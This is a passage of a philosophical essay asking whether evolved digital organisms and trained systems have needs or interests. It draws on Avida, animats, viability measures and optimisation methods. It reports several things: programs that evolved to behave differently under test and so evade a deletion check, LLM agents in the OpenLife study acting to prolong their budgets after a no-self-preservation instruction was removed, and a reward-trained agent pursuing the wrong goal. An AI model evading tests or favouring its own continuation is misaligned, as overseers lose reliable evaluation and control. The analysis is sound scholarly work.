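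A stronger sense of metabolism requires a creature to have its own supply of energy and to spend it on what it does. Boden thought that some robots might meet this condition but that virtual creatures could not. In a longer version of the paper, circulated in 1998, she allowed that many artificial-life programs crudely simulate metabolism in this sense. Avida's processor time is a real resource, as argued in the previous sections, but it is not energy that a program stores and uses up.

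Self-maintenance in the strongest sense requires a creature to use its energy to produce and maintain its own body, through exchanges of some complexity that it keeps in balance. This rules out virtual creatures and robots that are not biochemical.

Only the strongest sense of metabolism matters much for whether a thing has something to lose. A robot with a flat battery stays as it is until somebody charges it, but a starving bacterium loses the body it would need to recover. So someone could reject Boden's view that life requires metabolism and still think that this kind of metabolism gives bacteria needs.

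### Flames, hurricanes and other objections

A candle flame also helps keep itself going. It stays hot enough for combustion, vaporises wax for fuel, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste. Hurricanes maintain themselves too. If self-maintenance is enough to give something interests, then blowing out a candle seems to be bad for the flame.

Mossio and colleagues' third condition rules out functions for the parts of a flame, because the parts all combine to produce a single pattern and none makes a separate contribution. But they also say that a flame must behave in a certain way or cease to exist, and that self-maintaining systems have norms for this reason. On their account, then, a flame has norms even though its parts have no functions. Holm considers making the third condition a requirement for interests as well, but it is hard to see why having several parts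 that do different jobs should make it bad for a thing to stop existing.

Mark Bickhard drew a more promising distinction, which *Life as Plasmas* (2026) summarises. A flame is self-maintaining in a simple way, since it sustains its combustion but can't change what it does to find better conditions. A bacterium is *recursively* self-maintaining because when it senses conditions getting worse, it tumbles and swims off in another direction. Di Paolo's adaptivity excludes flames for much the same reason. Bich also argues that organisms regulate themselves, giving the example of bacteria that make the amino acid tryptophan only when they can't get it from outside. These accounts at least identify something the bacterium does about its own situation.

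Holm prefers to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests. He thinks a scientific account of goals may change our view of which things have goals, and he leaves open whether such interests matter morally. His position is consistent, but it makes interests of this kind very easy to have, like the good that Basl ascribes to a corkscrew. Even on this view, an avidian has a weaker claim to interests than a flame, because a flame, unlike an avidian, stops existing when its activity stops.

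Justin Garson made a related objection in *Against Organizational Functions* (2017), that the theory ascribes functions too liberally. Mossio and colleagues do allow, surprisingly, that the noise of a heart might have a secondary function where doctors use it for diagnosis, although it is the standard example of an effect that is not a function. They also count a trait as contributing if the system could survive without it but would have to organise itself differently, as people do when they lose their sight. On that reading, someone's fear of dogs might have the function of maintaining a way of life arranged around avoiding dogs. These cases give reason to doubt that every organisational function is good for its bearer. They don't show that an avidian has such functions, because its organisation does not maintain its parts on any reading.

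Reproduction seems to be a counterexample of the opposite kind, because a plant's seeds do not keep the plant alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual. They suggest that such traits have functions in a larger self-maintaining system of many individuals. Bich describes a later proposal by the same three philosophers, which treats parent and offspring as stages of one organisation that outlasts both. Artiga and Martinez objected that this turns the organisational theory into another theory about a trait's history. Mossio and Saborido replied that the theory does explain where traits come from, but by the maintenance of an organisation across generations rather than by natural selection.

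As Bich presents it, this proposal excludes avidians, because each stage must already be a self-maintaining system and an avidian isn't one. A defender could drop that requirement and say that the lineage maintains itself through copying, even though no member maintains itself. An avidian lineage is precarious in a way, because it disappears if its members stop copying while their competitors continue. But then the lineage would have something to lose, rather than any individual avidian, which is the same difficulty that the argument from selection faced.

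Basl and Sandler's example of a computer that responds to heat and infected files also challenges theories based on self-maintenance. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, criticises Basl and Sandler's solution for relying on selection and explores an organisational one. An organisational theorist can reply that the computer did not make its fan and doesn't renew it, and that the computer stays intact when switched off. On this theory, a system has interests because it makes the parts that keep it in existence. Holm concedes that a future robot might do that, and would then have interests too.

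Even if organisms differ from computers in this way, a bacterium's need to rebuild its membrane to continue existing is a need in the weak sense, like a car's need for petrol to run. Self-maintenance is a good reason to regard continued existence as the bacterium's own end, since its activity tends towards that end and nobody assigned it. But self-maintenance does not establish that ceasing to exist is bad for the bacterium, which is the gap Moosavi finds in the organisational theory.

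So self-maintenance may not be enough for needs in the strong sense. The case against the avidian having such needs is firmer, because it doesn't even maintain itself.

### What a precarious digital world would need

A designer could choose different rules from Avida's. Taylor expected that if designers built entropy into a digital world, its organisms would have to maintain themselves, and structures would decay without needing arbitrary devices like Tierra's reaper.

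Bich describes a 2001 chemical experiment that shows the simplest version of the self-maintenance that evolved programs lack. Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi studied a tiny sphere with a membrane of oleic acid. One reaction supplied new membrane molecules and another turned existing ones into waste. When the two reactions ran at the same rate, the sphere stayed the same size. When production was faster, it grew and could eventually divide, and when decay was faster, it broke down.

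The digital equivalent of the waste reaction would be a rule that instructions decay over time. This would not be enough to make repair evolve, as a rough calculation with the figures from the EQU experiment shows. Suppose each instruction had a 0.1% chance of decaying in each update. The ancestor used 15 instructions to copy itself, so decay would hit one of them after an average of

1 / (15 × 0.001) ≈ 67 updates.

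The ancestor executed 189 instructions to make an offspring, at about 30 per update, so it reproduced roughly every six updates. In a full grid every birth causes a death, so programs also lasted about six updates on average. Newborns would replace around nine in ten programs before decay stopped those programs from copying. A mutant that spent time on repair would usually lose to one that copied faster. The designers would have to make decay much faster, or births much rarer, for repair to be an advantage.

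Repair would also have to use up something the program could run out of. Checking code takes processor time, and a program can't restore a damaged instruction without some record of what it was. It might carry three copies of its code and use the majority version of each instruction, but this would make its genome much longer. In Avida a program can write any instruction as often as its code tells it to, unlike a cell, which has to find the atoms for every molecule it makes. If instructions were in limited supply, a program would have to collect them from its surroundings or from the remains of other programs. Taylor mentions "conservative logic", a model of computation inspired by physics, as a setting where heat and entropy have clearer counterparts.

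In such a world, a program could form the kind of circle that Bich describes. Its code for solving tasks would obtain processor time and spare instructions, which its repair code would use to restore both the task code and itself. If either part failed for long, both would decay. The danger would be real even though the designers had imposed it on purpose, as it is for a bacterium that someone deliberately starves.

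When Varela, Maturana and Uribe defined autopoiesis in 1974, they presented a computer model in which simulated particles form and maintain a membrane. Nothing in that model evolved by natural selection. Avida's programs do evolve, but they don't maintain themselves. *Life as Plasmas* describes a framework by Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues that treats self-maintenance and evolution as separate requirements for life, so a system can meet one without meeting the other.

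Even a program that repaired itself would not build the interpreter that carries out its instructions. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* compares the host system's contribution to laws of physics, and a bacterium doesn't make the laws of chemistry either. But the interpreter also resembles ribosomes, which carry out instructions when they build a cell's proteins, and a bacterium makes its own ribosomes. If the interpreter counts as machinery rather than physical law, even a self-repairing program would depend on an essential part that it neither makes nor repairs.

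*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and argues that no purely computational process could have the closed organisation of a living thing, because what a system computes depends on how an observer interprets it. But in the world just described, a program's code would decay or survive however anyone interpreted it, just as programs in Avida copy themselves however anyone interprets them. The problem with the interpreter is a better reason for doubt.

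### Recent systems with budgets

Some researchers have begun to make programs use energy to act. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs start out random and draw on a single limited supply of energy to run, interact and copy. Self-copying programs appeared and settled into strategies that did not destroy their partners, even when they had to get energy by solving tasks together. This is closer to a metabolism than Avida's merit is, because a program can't use the same energy for both calculating and copying. But these programs use energy only to act, and a precarious program would also need energy to stay as it is.

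Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried something similar with agents built on large language models. These agents are not digital organisms in the sense used here, since they do not evolve by copying themselves with errors. Six of them ran for about twelve weeks with internet access and the ability to make payments. Each model call used money from a budget that the researchers described as a metabolism, and they treated running out of money as death.

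None of the agents earned enough to keep going. They began with a balance of $600, and from 9 May the researchers kept them running with a basic income of $15 a day. One agent sold a book of its essays for $5. The agents saved money and changed their strategies as funds ran low, but this is weak evidence that the budget gave them a goal of their own, because the researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and had told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these changes from behaviour that emerged by itself, and they do not claim to have achieved autopoiesis.

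The budget also differs from a bacterium's metabolism because the agents paid for activity, not upkeep. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking every five minutes through the night and going back to sleep. It could run longer after the researchers let it sleep more. An agent that ran out of money would stop, but its memory files would not decay, and it could start again whenever someone paid.

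## What evolved programs do about their own survival, and how to measure it

A hare that freezes when a fox is near seems to have something to lose. If an evolved program also responds to threats in ways that keep it running, its behaviour might be evidence that it has a stake in its own survival. This proposal differs from the one about self-maintenance, because a robot can back away from a staircase without rebuilding its own parts. But selection has no general tendency to produce self-preserving behaviour, and in Avida it has also produced the opposite.

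### Copying and long life

Selection favours whatever leaves more working copies, and it favours survival only where surviving helps with that. Suppose a short-lived program copies itself every hour and dies as soon as it has made its second copy. A long-lived program never dies on its own, but it takes five hours to make each copy. If we start with one newborn of each, the short-lived type numbers 2 after an hour, then 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, with each number the sum of the two before it. After ten hours there are 144 short-lived programs and 4 long-lived ones. After 20 hours there are 17,711 and 16. If the memory then fills up and the system deletes programs at random, both types lose the same proportion, so the long-lived type soon disappears.

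A long life helps a program spread if it doesn't slow copying. One mutant of the short-lived program that kept copying every hour and never died would become 1,024 programs after ten hours. But avoiding death usually takes time that a program could spend on copying. The short-lived population grows by a factor of about 1.618 an hour, and an immortal type that makes a copy every T hours grows by 2^(1/T), so the two grow equally fast when T is about 1.44. An immortal mutant that needed an hour and a half for each copy would grow more slowly than the short-lived program and be outcompeted.

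Copying quickly isn't enough either, because the copies have to work. In the 2001 experiment behind "survival of the flattest", Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations in Avida, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. When the researchers made the two programs compete at increasingly high mutation rates, the slower copier eventually won in all 12 pairs, because mutations did less damage to its offspring, not because it lived longer.

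In some versions of Avida, a program that divides leaves two daughters, one in a neighbouring cell and one in the parent's place. *More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) used such a version. Unless we count the daughter that replaces the parent as the parent itself, no program in that experiment could both reproduce and survive.

### Programs that evolved to destroy themselves

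A program can also help its genes to spread by dying without reproducing. Vostinar (2017), in *Suicide, Signals, and Symbionts*, explains this with an inequality from the biologist William Hamilton. Selection favours a costly act towards another organism if

C < r × B,

where C is the cost to the one that acts, B is the benefit to the other, and r is how closely the two are related. Both C and B are amounts of reproduction. If dying costs a program one future copy and r is 0.5, its death has to bring its relatives more than two extra copies.

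Some *E. coli* bacteria burst and release a toxin that kills their unrelated neighbours. Their relatives are usually resistant and benefit from the reduced competition. Goings, Clune, Ofria and Pennock modelled this in Avida in *Kin Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters* (2004). According to Johnson and colleagues, self-destruction evolved there even though the programs could not communicate. It was most likely to evolve when relatives lived close together, and less likely when the system scattered them at random.

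*Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) tested whether a benefit to relatives was enough to make self-destruction evolve. The researchers turned off the rewards for logic tasks and fixed every genome at 100 instructions. Mutation could introduce a self-destruct instruction, which had a 5% chance of working each time a program executed it. If it worked, the program died and any relatives within two cells ran five times faster, a speed increase their offspring inherited. Neighbours counted as relatives if their genomes differed from the dead program's in at most three places. In a second version, the death instead divided the speed of unrelated neighbours by five. In the controls, the death had no effect on neighbours.

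The researchers ran each version 30 times for about 2,000 generations. By the end, 12.52% of programs executed the instruction when it helped relatives and 7.11% when it harmed others, compared with 0.09% in the controls. Far fewer than 12.52% died this way, because 19 out of 20 attempts failed. Programs evolved to destroy themselves only when their deaths gave their relatives an advantage.

The share of programs that executed the version that helps relatives also depended on which programs counted as relatives. It was 7.58% when only exact copies counted, but 0.05% when every program did, because programs without the instruction then benefited from others' deaths without sacrificing themselves. Early in the runs where every program counted, a death benefited an average of 18.31 neighbours that lacked the instruction, compared with 4.72 when relatives could have at most three differences.

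Biologists still argue about inclusive fitness, a way of measuring fitness that includes an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend it against claims in recent papers that it can't explain extreme altruism in social insects. The Avida result doesn't depend on who is right, because the populations differed only in what a program's death did to its neighbours.

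Johnson and colleagues let programs sense how many relatives were nearby before exploding. One instruction checked what proportion of the 5 × 5 block of cells around a program held its relatives, and set one of the program's registers to "true" if the proportion was below a threshold. A second instruction gave the program a 5% chance of exploding if that register held "true", and the explosion killed every unrelated program in the block. After 30,000 updates, programs executed the explode instruction a median of 2.00 times and the sensing instruction a median of 1.03 times, compared with 0.04 for an instruction that did nothing. Programs that could sense their relatives killed more competitors per explosion, and they won when the researchers made them compete with programs that exploded without sensing.

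The researchers supplied both instructions, and Avida itself compared the genomes, so only the use of these tools evolved. Even so, the result is a problem for inferring a stake in survival from behaviour. These programs gathered information about their surroundings, acted on it, and died as a result. If acting flexibly towards an outcome were enough to make it good for the program, dying would be good for these programs. A defender of that view could reply that the spread of their genes is what is good for them, but then the benefit would again go to the lineage, after the program itself had ceased to exist.

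Self-sacrifice also doesn't show that a program has nothing to lose, since a parent who dies saving a child loses a great deal. Hamilton's inequality can't be used to decide whether a program has anything to lose, because its C term measures only lost reproduction. C could be zero for the death of a sterile program, but it could also be zero for the death of a woman past childbearing age, even though she has much to lose.

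### Programs that behaved differently under test

A striking case of apparent self-preservation in Avida arose by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them, including one from Charles Ofria. He was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He set up Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

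Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so the test recorded no copying and the system let them through. Back in the normal environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had. Lehman and colleagues compare this to "playing dead" in front of a predator.

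Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because programs evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could run faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

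Mutants varied in how their behaviour depended on the numbers they read. The system deleted those that copied themselves quickly when they read the test's numbers, but kept a mutant that did so only when it read other numbers, and that mutant then left more offspring than its neighbours. This didn't require a program to represent the test as a test or to have any information about its purpose. The same kind of selection led a few of the Z80 programs described earlier to halt during their test but not afterwards.

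The first trick protected the individual program, which would have been deleted if it had copied itself at full speed during the test. This is a real case of evolved behaviour that responds to a threat and keeps the program in existence. The second trick, performing the task at random, made an individual mutant less likely to survive, since a mutant that never performed the task would have passed every time. The habit spread because the mutants that passed the test copied themselves faster. Programs in one experiment therefore evolved both to avoid deletion and to risk it, depending on which left more copies.

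An opossum that plays dead probably does so because the habit saved its ancestors. Most of us think the opossum has something to lose, mainly because we believe it can suffer, or at least that it is a living animal the predator would destroy, rather than because it plays dead. Without a reason like these, we know only that the behaviour of Ofria's programs prevented their deletion, not whether deletion was bad for them.

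### Two animats with the same behaviour

Internal structure might settle the matter if behaviour can't. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two evolved animats, or simulated animals, that perform the same task perfectly but are built differently. They lived in a 16 by 36 grid where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. To score, an animat had to move under blocks of size 1 ("food") and avoid blocks of size 3 ("danger").

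Each animat had a small network of on-off switches for a brain, with up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. The brains started with no connections. The computer scored each animat by how many blocks it correctly caught or avoided, and used the scores to choose which animats to copy, with mutations, into the next generation. Because the animats did not copy themselves, they are not digital organisms in the strict sense. Albantakis and her colleagues ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats with perfect scores.

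In one brain that performed the task perfectly, signals ran only forwards, from sensors through hidden elements to motors. In another, two hidden elements also fed back into each other. An observer could say with perfect accuracy that either animat tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but Albantakis points out that this is because the researchers selected animats for doing so. The description is about the animat's world and leaves open whether anything in the animat amounts to a goal.

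Albantakis argues that a system can have a goal of its own only if it is a single entity with its own causal boundary, which she tests with integrated information theory. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory to explain consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ, is roughly the least information a system would lose about its own past and future states if it were cut into parts. Φ is above zero only if every part affects the rest and the rest affects it. The forward-only brain has a Φ of zero, so Albantakis regards it as "a cascade of switches" with no boundary of its own. In the other brain, the two hidden elements that feed back into each other have a Φ above zero and form a minimal entity.

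Albantakis thinks that real goals would require "an enormous amount of mechanisms". The second animat's two-element core has at most three (each element, and possibly the pair), so she does not conclude that it has goals. Her criterion is a necessary condition for having goals, and the first animat fails it. She also reports that integration was no advantage in this simple world, since 6 of the 13 types of animat that performed the task perfectly had feedback connections and 7 did not. In a harder version of the task that required more memory, the animats evolved more integrated brains.

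Integrated information theory is heavily contested. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this and concluded that such a grid would be conscious, which many critics thought refuted the theory. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Albantakis acknowledges that a forward-only network with enough elements and time could perform any task that an integrated one can. Another objection, the "unfolding argument", starts from this fact. If two systems always behave alike, no experiment on their behaviour could show that only one has goals of its own.

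Albantakis says that information must be physically instantiated to have causal effects, but her animats' brains were networks simulated on an ordinary computer. Tononi and Christof Koch have argued that a conventional computer simulating a brain would have hardly any of the brain's integration, because integration depends on how the hardware is connected. By that reasoning, the two animats might not differ in Φ unless someone built their brains out of physical switches. The same would apply to avidians, which all run on the same kind of processor whatever their code.

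Even if we set these objections aside and grant that the second animat contains a genuine entity, that entity has no evident stake in catching blocks. An animat that misses every block still goes through all its trials, and the only consequence is that the computer makes fewer copies of it. Integration may bear on whether there is a subject that things could be good or bad for, but we can't infer from it what those things would be.

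### Measures of viability

Other researchers have tried to define survival precisely enough to measure it. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote that an animal has "essential variables", such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within certain limits for the animal to live. He counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps them there. A Tierran program's place in the reaper's queue might be such a variable. But Ray's ancestor runs the same code whether it is near the top or the bottom, so it does nothing to regulate its place.

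The cognitive scientist Randall Beer applied a similar idea to a much simpler thing. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One pattern of five "on" cells, the glider, repeats its shape every four steps, each time shifted one cell diagonally. Beer sorted the patterns that can surround a glider into those that destroy it and those it survives, some of which change its position or phase. The result is a complete account of what a glider can survive, with no reference to ancestors, designers or goals. But few people would conclude that something bad happens to a glider when the surrounding cells destroy it. Knowing the conditions under which a thing continues to exist therefore doesn't establish that it has an interest in them.

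Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, went further and measured whether a system *uses* information about its surroundings to stay in existence. They compare how the system fares in fact with how it would fare if someone scrambled the correlations between it and its environment:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

V is the system's viability, or degree of existence, at some later time. If ΔV is positive, the information helped the system keep existing.

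Three of their examples show how this works. If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year, so a rock's score is close to zero. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean also scores close to zero over the next hour, although it needs a constant flow of energy, unlike a rock. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter scores high, because if we move it to another forest, its memories no longer match the hiding places and it is more likely to die. The measure therefore separates the bird from the hurricane, which theories based on self-maintenance have trouble doing.

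Kolchinsky and Wolpert also worked through a numerical example. Food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle, knowing which one. It moves towards the food and eats if it comes within one place of it. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a disordered "death" state that it has almost no chance of leaving. Knowing which of five equally likely places holds the food takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the agent can reach the three middle places without moving, so it only has to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so knowing which is the case takes about 1.37 bits. They call these 1.37 bits semantic information, meaning information that matters for the agent's survival, and treat the rest as meaningless to it. After five steps, scrambling everything the agent knew lowered its viability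 by about 22.1 bits. In a variation where the agent moves away from food, scrambling raises its viability.

That last figure is in bits because Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as negative entropy. Entropy is high when a system could be in any of many states and low when it is confined to a few, as a living cell has to be. This definition works badly for an avidian. When a newborn overwrites it, its place on the grid still holds an orderly program, so the entropy may hardly change. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge the general problem, noting that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They mention an alternative measure, the probability that the system is still in one of the states in which it can keep itself going. Nobody can list those states for a bacterium, but for an avidian we can check whether the program is still there.

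In the decaying digital world described earlier, we could apply the formula to a program with a sensor that detects which neighbouring cell holds spare instructions for repairs. Researchers could run a thousand copies with working sensors and another thousand in which each copy received a reading meant for a different one. Each reading would be as common as before but would no longer match the program's surroundings. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second were intact after a day, the score would be 0.5.

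An ordinary avidian would score near zero. If it received numbers that didn't match those Avida used to check its answers, it would lose its rewards and copy itself more slowly, but it would last about as long. Its score might be slightly negative, since slow copiers produce fewer offspring that could overwrite them. Ofria's first set of programs would score above zero, because they relied on a correlation to avoid deletion, and he in effect scrambled it when he replaced the test's fixed inputs with random ones.

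Johnson and colleagues' exploding programs are an unusual case, because what they sense about their relatives helps those relatives but has almost no effect on their own survival. If someone scrambled that information, the register would hold "true" just as often, but in the wrong places. The programs would blow themselves up about as often but kill fewer competitors.

### Whether a positive score makes survival good

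Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast their measure with those that start from a goal the scientist has assigned, such as making money on the stock market. They say an autonomous agent has self-maintenance as an intrinsic goal, whatever its evolutionary history. But they also say that the scientist chooses the viability function. They give three reasons why this is less arbitrary than choosing a goal: the function applies to any physical system, an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else, and scientists may eventually be able to derive the function from the system's own dynamics.

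Their second reason, that an agent must survive to reach its other goals, supports only a weak need, because it makes survival matter to the agent only if those goals already do. The exploding programs are also an exception to it, since they do what selection favoured by ceasing to exist. Deriving the function from the system's dynamics would remove the scientist's choice, but, as with Beer's glider, we would know exactly in which states a thing persists and still have no reason to call those states good.

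The same gap appears in how they describe negative scores. They give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, and say that such a system behaves "pathologically" and takes "the wrong actions". This sounds natural because most people already believe that starving is bad for a bacterium, or at least a failure of some kind, but that belief isn't part of the formula. A guided missile would also get a negative score, because it uses information about its target to destroy itself, even though it is working perfectly.

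Even Basl and Sandler's computer with the automatic fan would get a positive score, because it would overheat if somebody scrambled its temperature readings. Anyone who took a positive score as proof that survival is good for the system would have to say that overheating is bad for the computer itself, not just for its owner.

The measure can still show by experiment that a program's behaviour depends on information about its surroundings and that this dependence keeps the program in existence. This is some evidence that survival is an end of the program's own, especially if nobody designed the behaviour. Ofria, for example, did not design his programs to evade his test. But this evidence doesn't show that failing to survive would harm the program.

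A low score is not evidence that a thing has nothing to lose. A patient under general anaesthetic depends on the surgical team and uses very little information about the operating theatre to stay alive. Scrambling that information would barely change the patient's chance of surviving the next hour, but the patient has as much to lose as anyone else in the room.

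## How evolved programs compare with optimisation procedures and the systems they train

Engineers evolve antenna designs through variation and selection, the processes that also shape avidians. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* classes digital evolution as a form of evolutionary computation, which includes those engineering methods. Other procedures train neural networks, which are simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Few people think that a spam filter needs anything for its own sake. If much the same kind of process produces spam filters and avidians, anyone who thinks that avidians have needs and spam filters don't has to identify a relevant difference between them.

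### Four ways to produce EQU

EQU, the logic task that earned avidians their largest reward, is a convenient test case because very different procedures can perform it. For a pair of binary digits, the correct answer is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ.

In Avida, a program that performs EQU gets more processor time and so copies itself sooner. If fᵢ is the growth rate of program i, the chance that i is the parent of the next newborn is roughly

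pᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N),

where N is the number of programs. At each birth the parent copies its own genome, with occasional errors, and the newborn overwrites another program or the parent itself. The formula describes the result, but no part of the software calculates pᵢ.

A genetic algorithm does calculate it. Ofria and Wilke describe the method as a recipe: create random candidate solutions, score each one, select some of them largely by score, vary those, and repeat until a candidate is good enough. For EQU, the candidates could be small circuits, scored by how many of the four cases they get right. One common version chooses parents with probability proportional to score, which gives the same formula with fᵢ as the score. If four circuits score 4, 2, 2 and 0, their chances of being the next parent are 50%, 25%, 25% and 0%. The circuits contain no copying code, so the algorithm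 copies the chosen ones itself, makes random changes or splices parts of two together, and usually deletes the old generation.

Gradient descent usually works on one network instead of a population. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. For each weight w, the computer works out the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises as w increases, and moves w the other way:

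new w = w − η × gradient,

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose w is 0.5, and increasing it by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.02. The gradient is then 2, and with η at 0.1 the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. The computer adjusts every weight like this, over and over, until the network gives the right answer in all four cases. It copies nothing and discards only the old values of the weights.

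Reinforcement learning does not supply correct answers. The system takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and the action affects what situation, or "state", comes next. For EQU, a system could build a circuit by adding one nand gate at a time, with a reward of 1 if the finished circuit works and 0 otherwise. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate:

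new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose all the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the system finishes a working circuit, its estimate for adding the last gate rises to 0.5. The next time it builds that circuit, its estimate for adding the second-to-last gate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although adding that gate earned no reward. The philosopher Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that credit for a reward passes back through the actions that led to it. Q-learning changes the estimates of a single system and discards the old ones.

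### The procedure and its product

Gradient descent is a method of calculation and doesn't want a low loss. The loss falls because each step follows the slope downward. Whether the resulting network has goals is a separate question. Natural selection has no goals but produced animals that do, and a method with a precisely stated objective can produce something without goals, such as a circuit that computes EQU.

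Even when a trained system seems to pursue something, it may not be what the procedure rewarded, so inferring the system's goal from its reward can be a mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead.

An avidian should therefore be compared with a candidate circuit or a network, not with the algorithm that changes it. The table makes this comparison and includes a bacterium as a fifth case.

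| | Who does the copying? | What sets the standard of success? | What persists? | What does failure cost it? | Does it act in an environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | The cell, with machinery it builds | Its surroundings; nobody calculates a score | A body that the cell keeps rebuilding, and a lineage | Its body, if it starves | Yes: it moves, feeds and alters its surroundings |
| Avidian | The program, with an interpreter it did not build | Competition for space and processor time, plus rewards that researchers choose | The program, until a newborn overwrites it, and a lineage | Offspring, but not usually its own existence | In a limited way: it reads numbers, outputs answers and overwrites neighbours |
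| Candidate in a genetic algorithm | The algorithm | A score that the designer defines | Copies of high-scoring candidates | Its chance of being copied | Only if the designer's test includes one |
| Network trained by gradient descent | Nobody; there is usually one network | A loss that the designer defines | The network, with new weights | Its old weights | Not when it trains on a fixed set of examples |
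| System trained by reinforcement learning | Nobody; there is usually one system | A reward that the designer defines | The system, with new estimates or weights | Its old estimates or weights | Yes: its actions affect what it faces next |

Avidians resemble bacteria most closely in how they reproduce. An avidian with a broken copying loop leaves no offspring, whereas a genetic algorithm will copy any candidate that scores well. Cicala and colleagues found that self-copying affects how evolution proceeds. When their Z80 programs had to copy themselves, the programs that solved a given task came from a wider variety of populations for other tasks than when the system did the copying. Extra mutations in the version with built-in copying did not remove this difference. But it is hard to see why self-copying should give a program needs, when a mule needs food even though it does not copy itself.

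The words used for failure can also mislead. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes a newborn avidian's predecessor in its cell as "killed and overwritten". A genetic algorithm does much the same to its old candidates, but programmers call this deletion. A network that gives a wrong answer during training continues to exist with slightly different weights, so it is more like an animal that learns from a mistake than one that dies of it. Unlike a bacterium that dies, none of these programs loses a body that its own activity was maintaining.

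A system trained by reinforcement learning acts more like a bacterium than an avidian does. Its actions change the situation it must respond to next, as a bacterium's do, whereas an ordinary avidian's outputs change how fast it runs but not which numbers it reads next. The five cases therefore do not form a single scale from living things to mere calculation.

### Explicit and implicit fitness

A genetic algorithm makes fitness explicit by using a fitness function to score each candidate, then using the scores to choose which candidates to copy. Fitness is implicit in nature, where the number of offspring a bacterium leaves depends on everything that happens to it, and nobody calculates a score beforehand.

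One way to distinguish evolved programs from optimisation procedures is to hold the score constant. A genetic algorithm would then copy candidates at random. Gradient descent would never change the weights, because a constant loss has a gradient of zero. In Q-learning, if every reward were zero, estimates that started at zero would stay there. But if researchers turn off all the task rewards in Avida, programs that copy themselves faster still displace the others.

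Avida with rewards is a mixed case. Researchers choose the tasks and what happens when a program completes them, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* points out. But they do not score copying, which also affects how fast a program multiplies. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced to EQU, one mutation cut fitness by more than half because it disrupted copying, and the next mutation undid the damage.

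The explicit part can also change how programs reproduce. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the Z80's block-copy instructions, a loop evolved that copied programs byte by byte. It took over consistently only in populations with tasks. Without tasks, it had not fully replaced the older way of copying after ten million epochs. The loop left room for code that solved tasks, so a standard people had imposed helped determine which way of copying became dominant.

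Tierra and the soups of random strings are closer to natural selection. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that Tierra's programs "have no goals", whereas Avida "adds a concept of fitness". They seem to mean that nobody set Tierra's programs a task, since they give no argument about whether a program could have its own goal. People still chose Tierra's reaper and the soups' programming languages, so both involve some human design.

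A follow-up to the soup experiments shows that finding a self-copier differs from selecting for one. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that ran each program alongside random strings and checked whether most of its bytes survived five rounds of copying. On average, the detector tested about 5 million programs from a soup of interacting strings before finding the first self-copier, but only about 450,000 when strings were generated at random, with each byte equally likely to be an instruction or not. This weakens the earlier conclusion that self-copiers arise mostly because strings rewrite one another.

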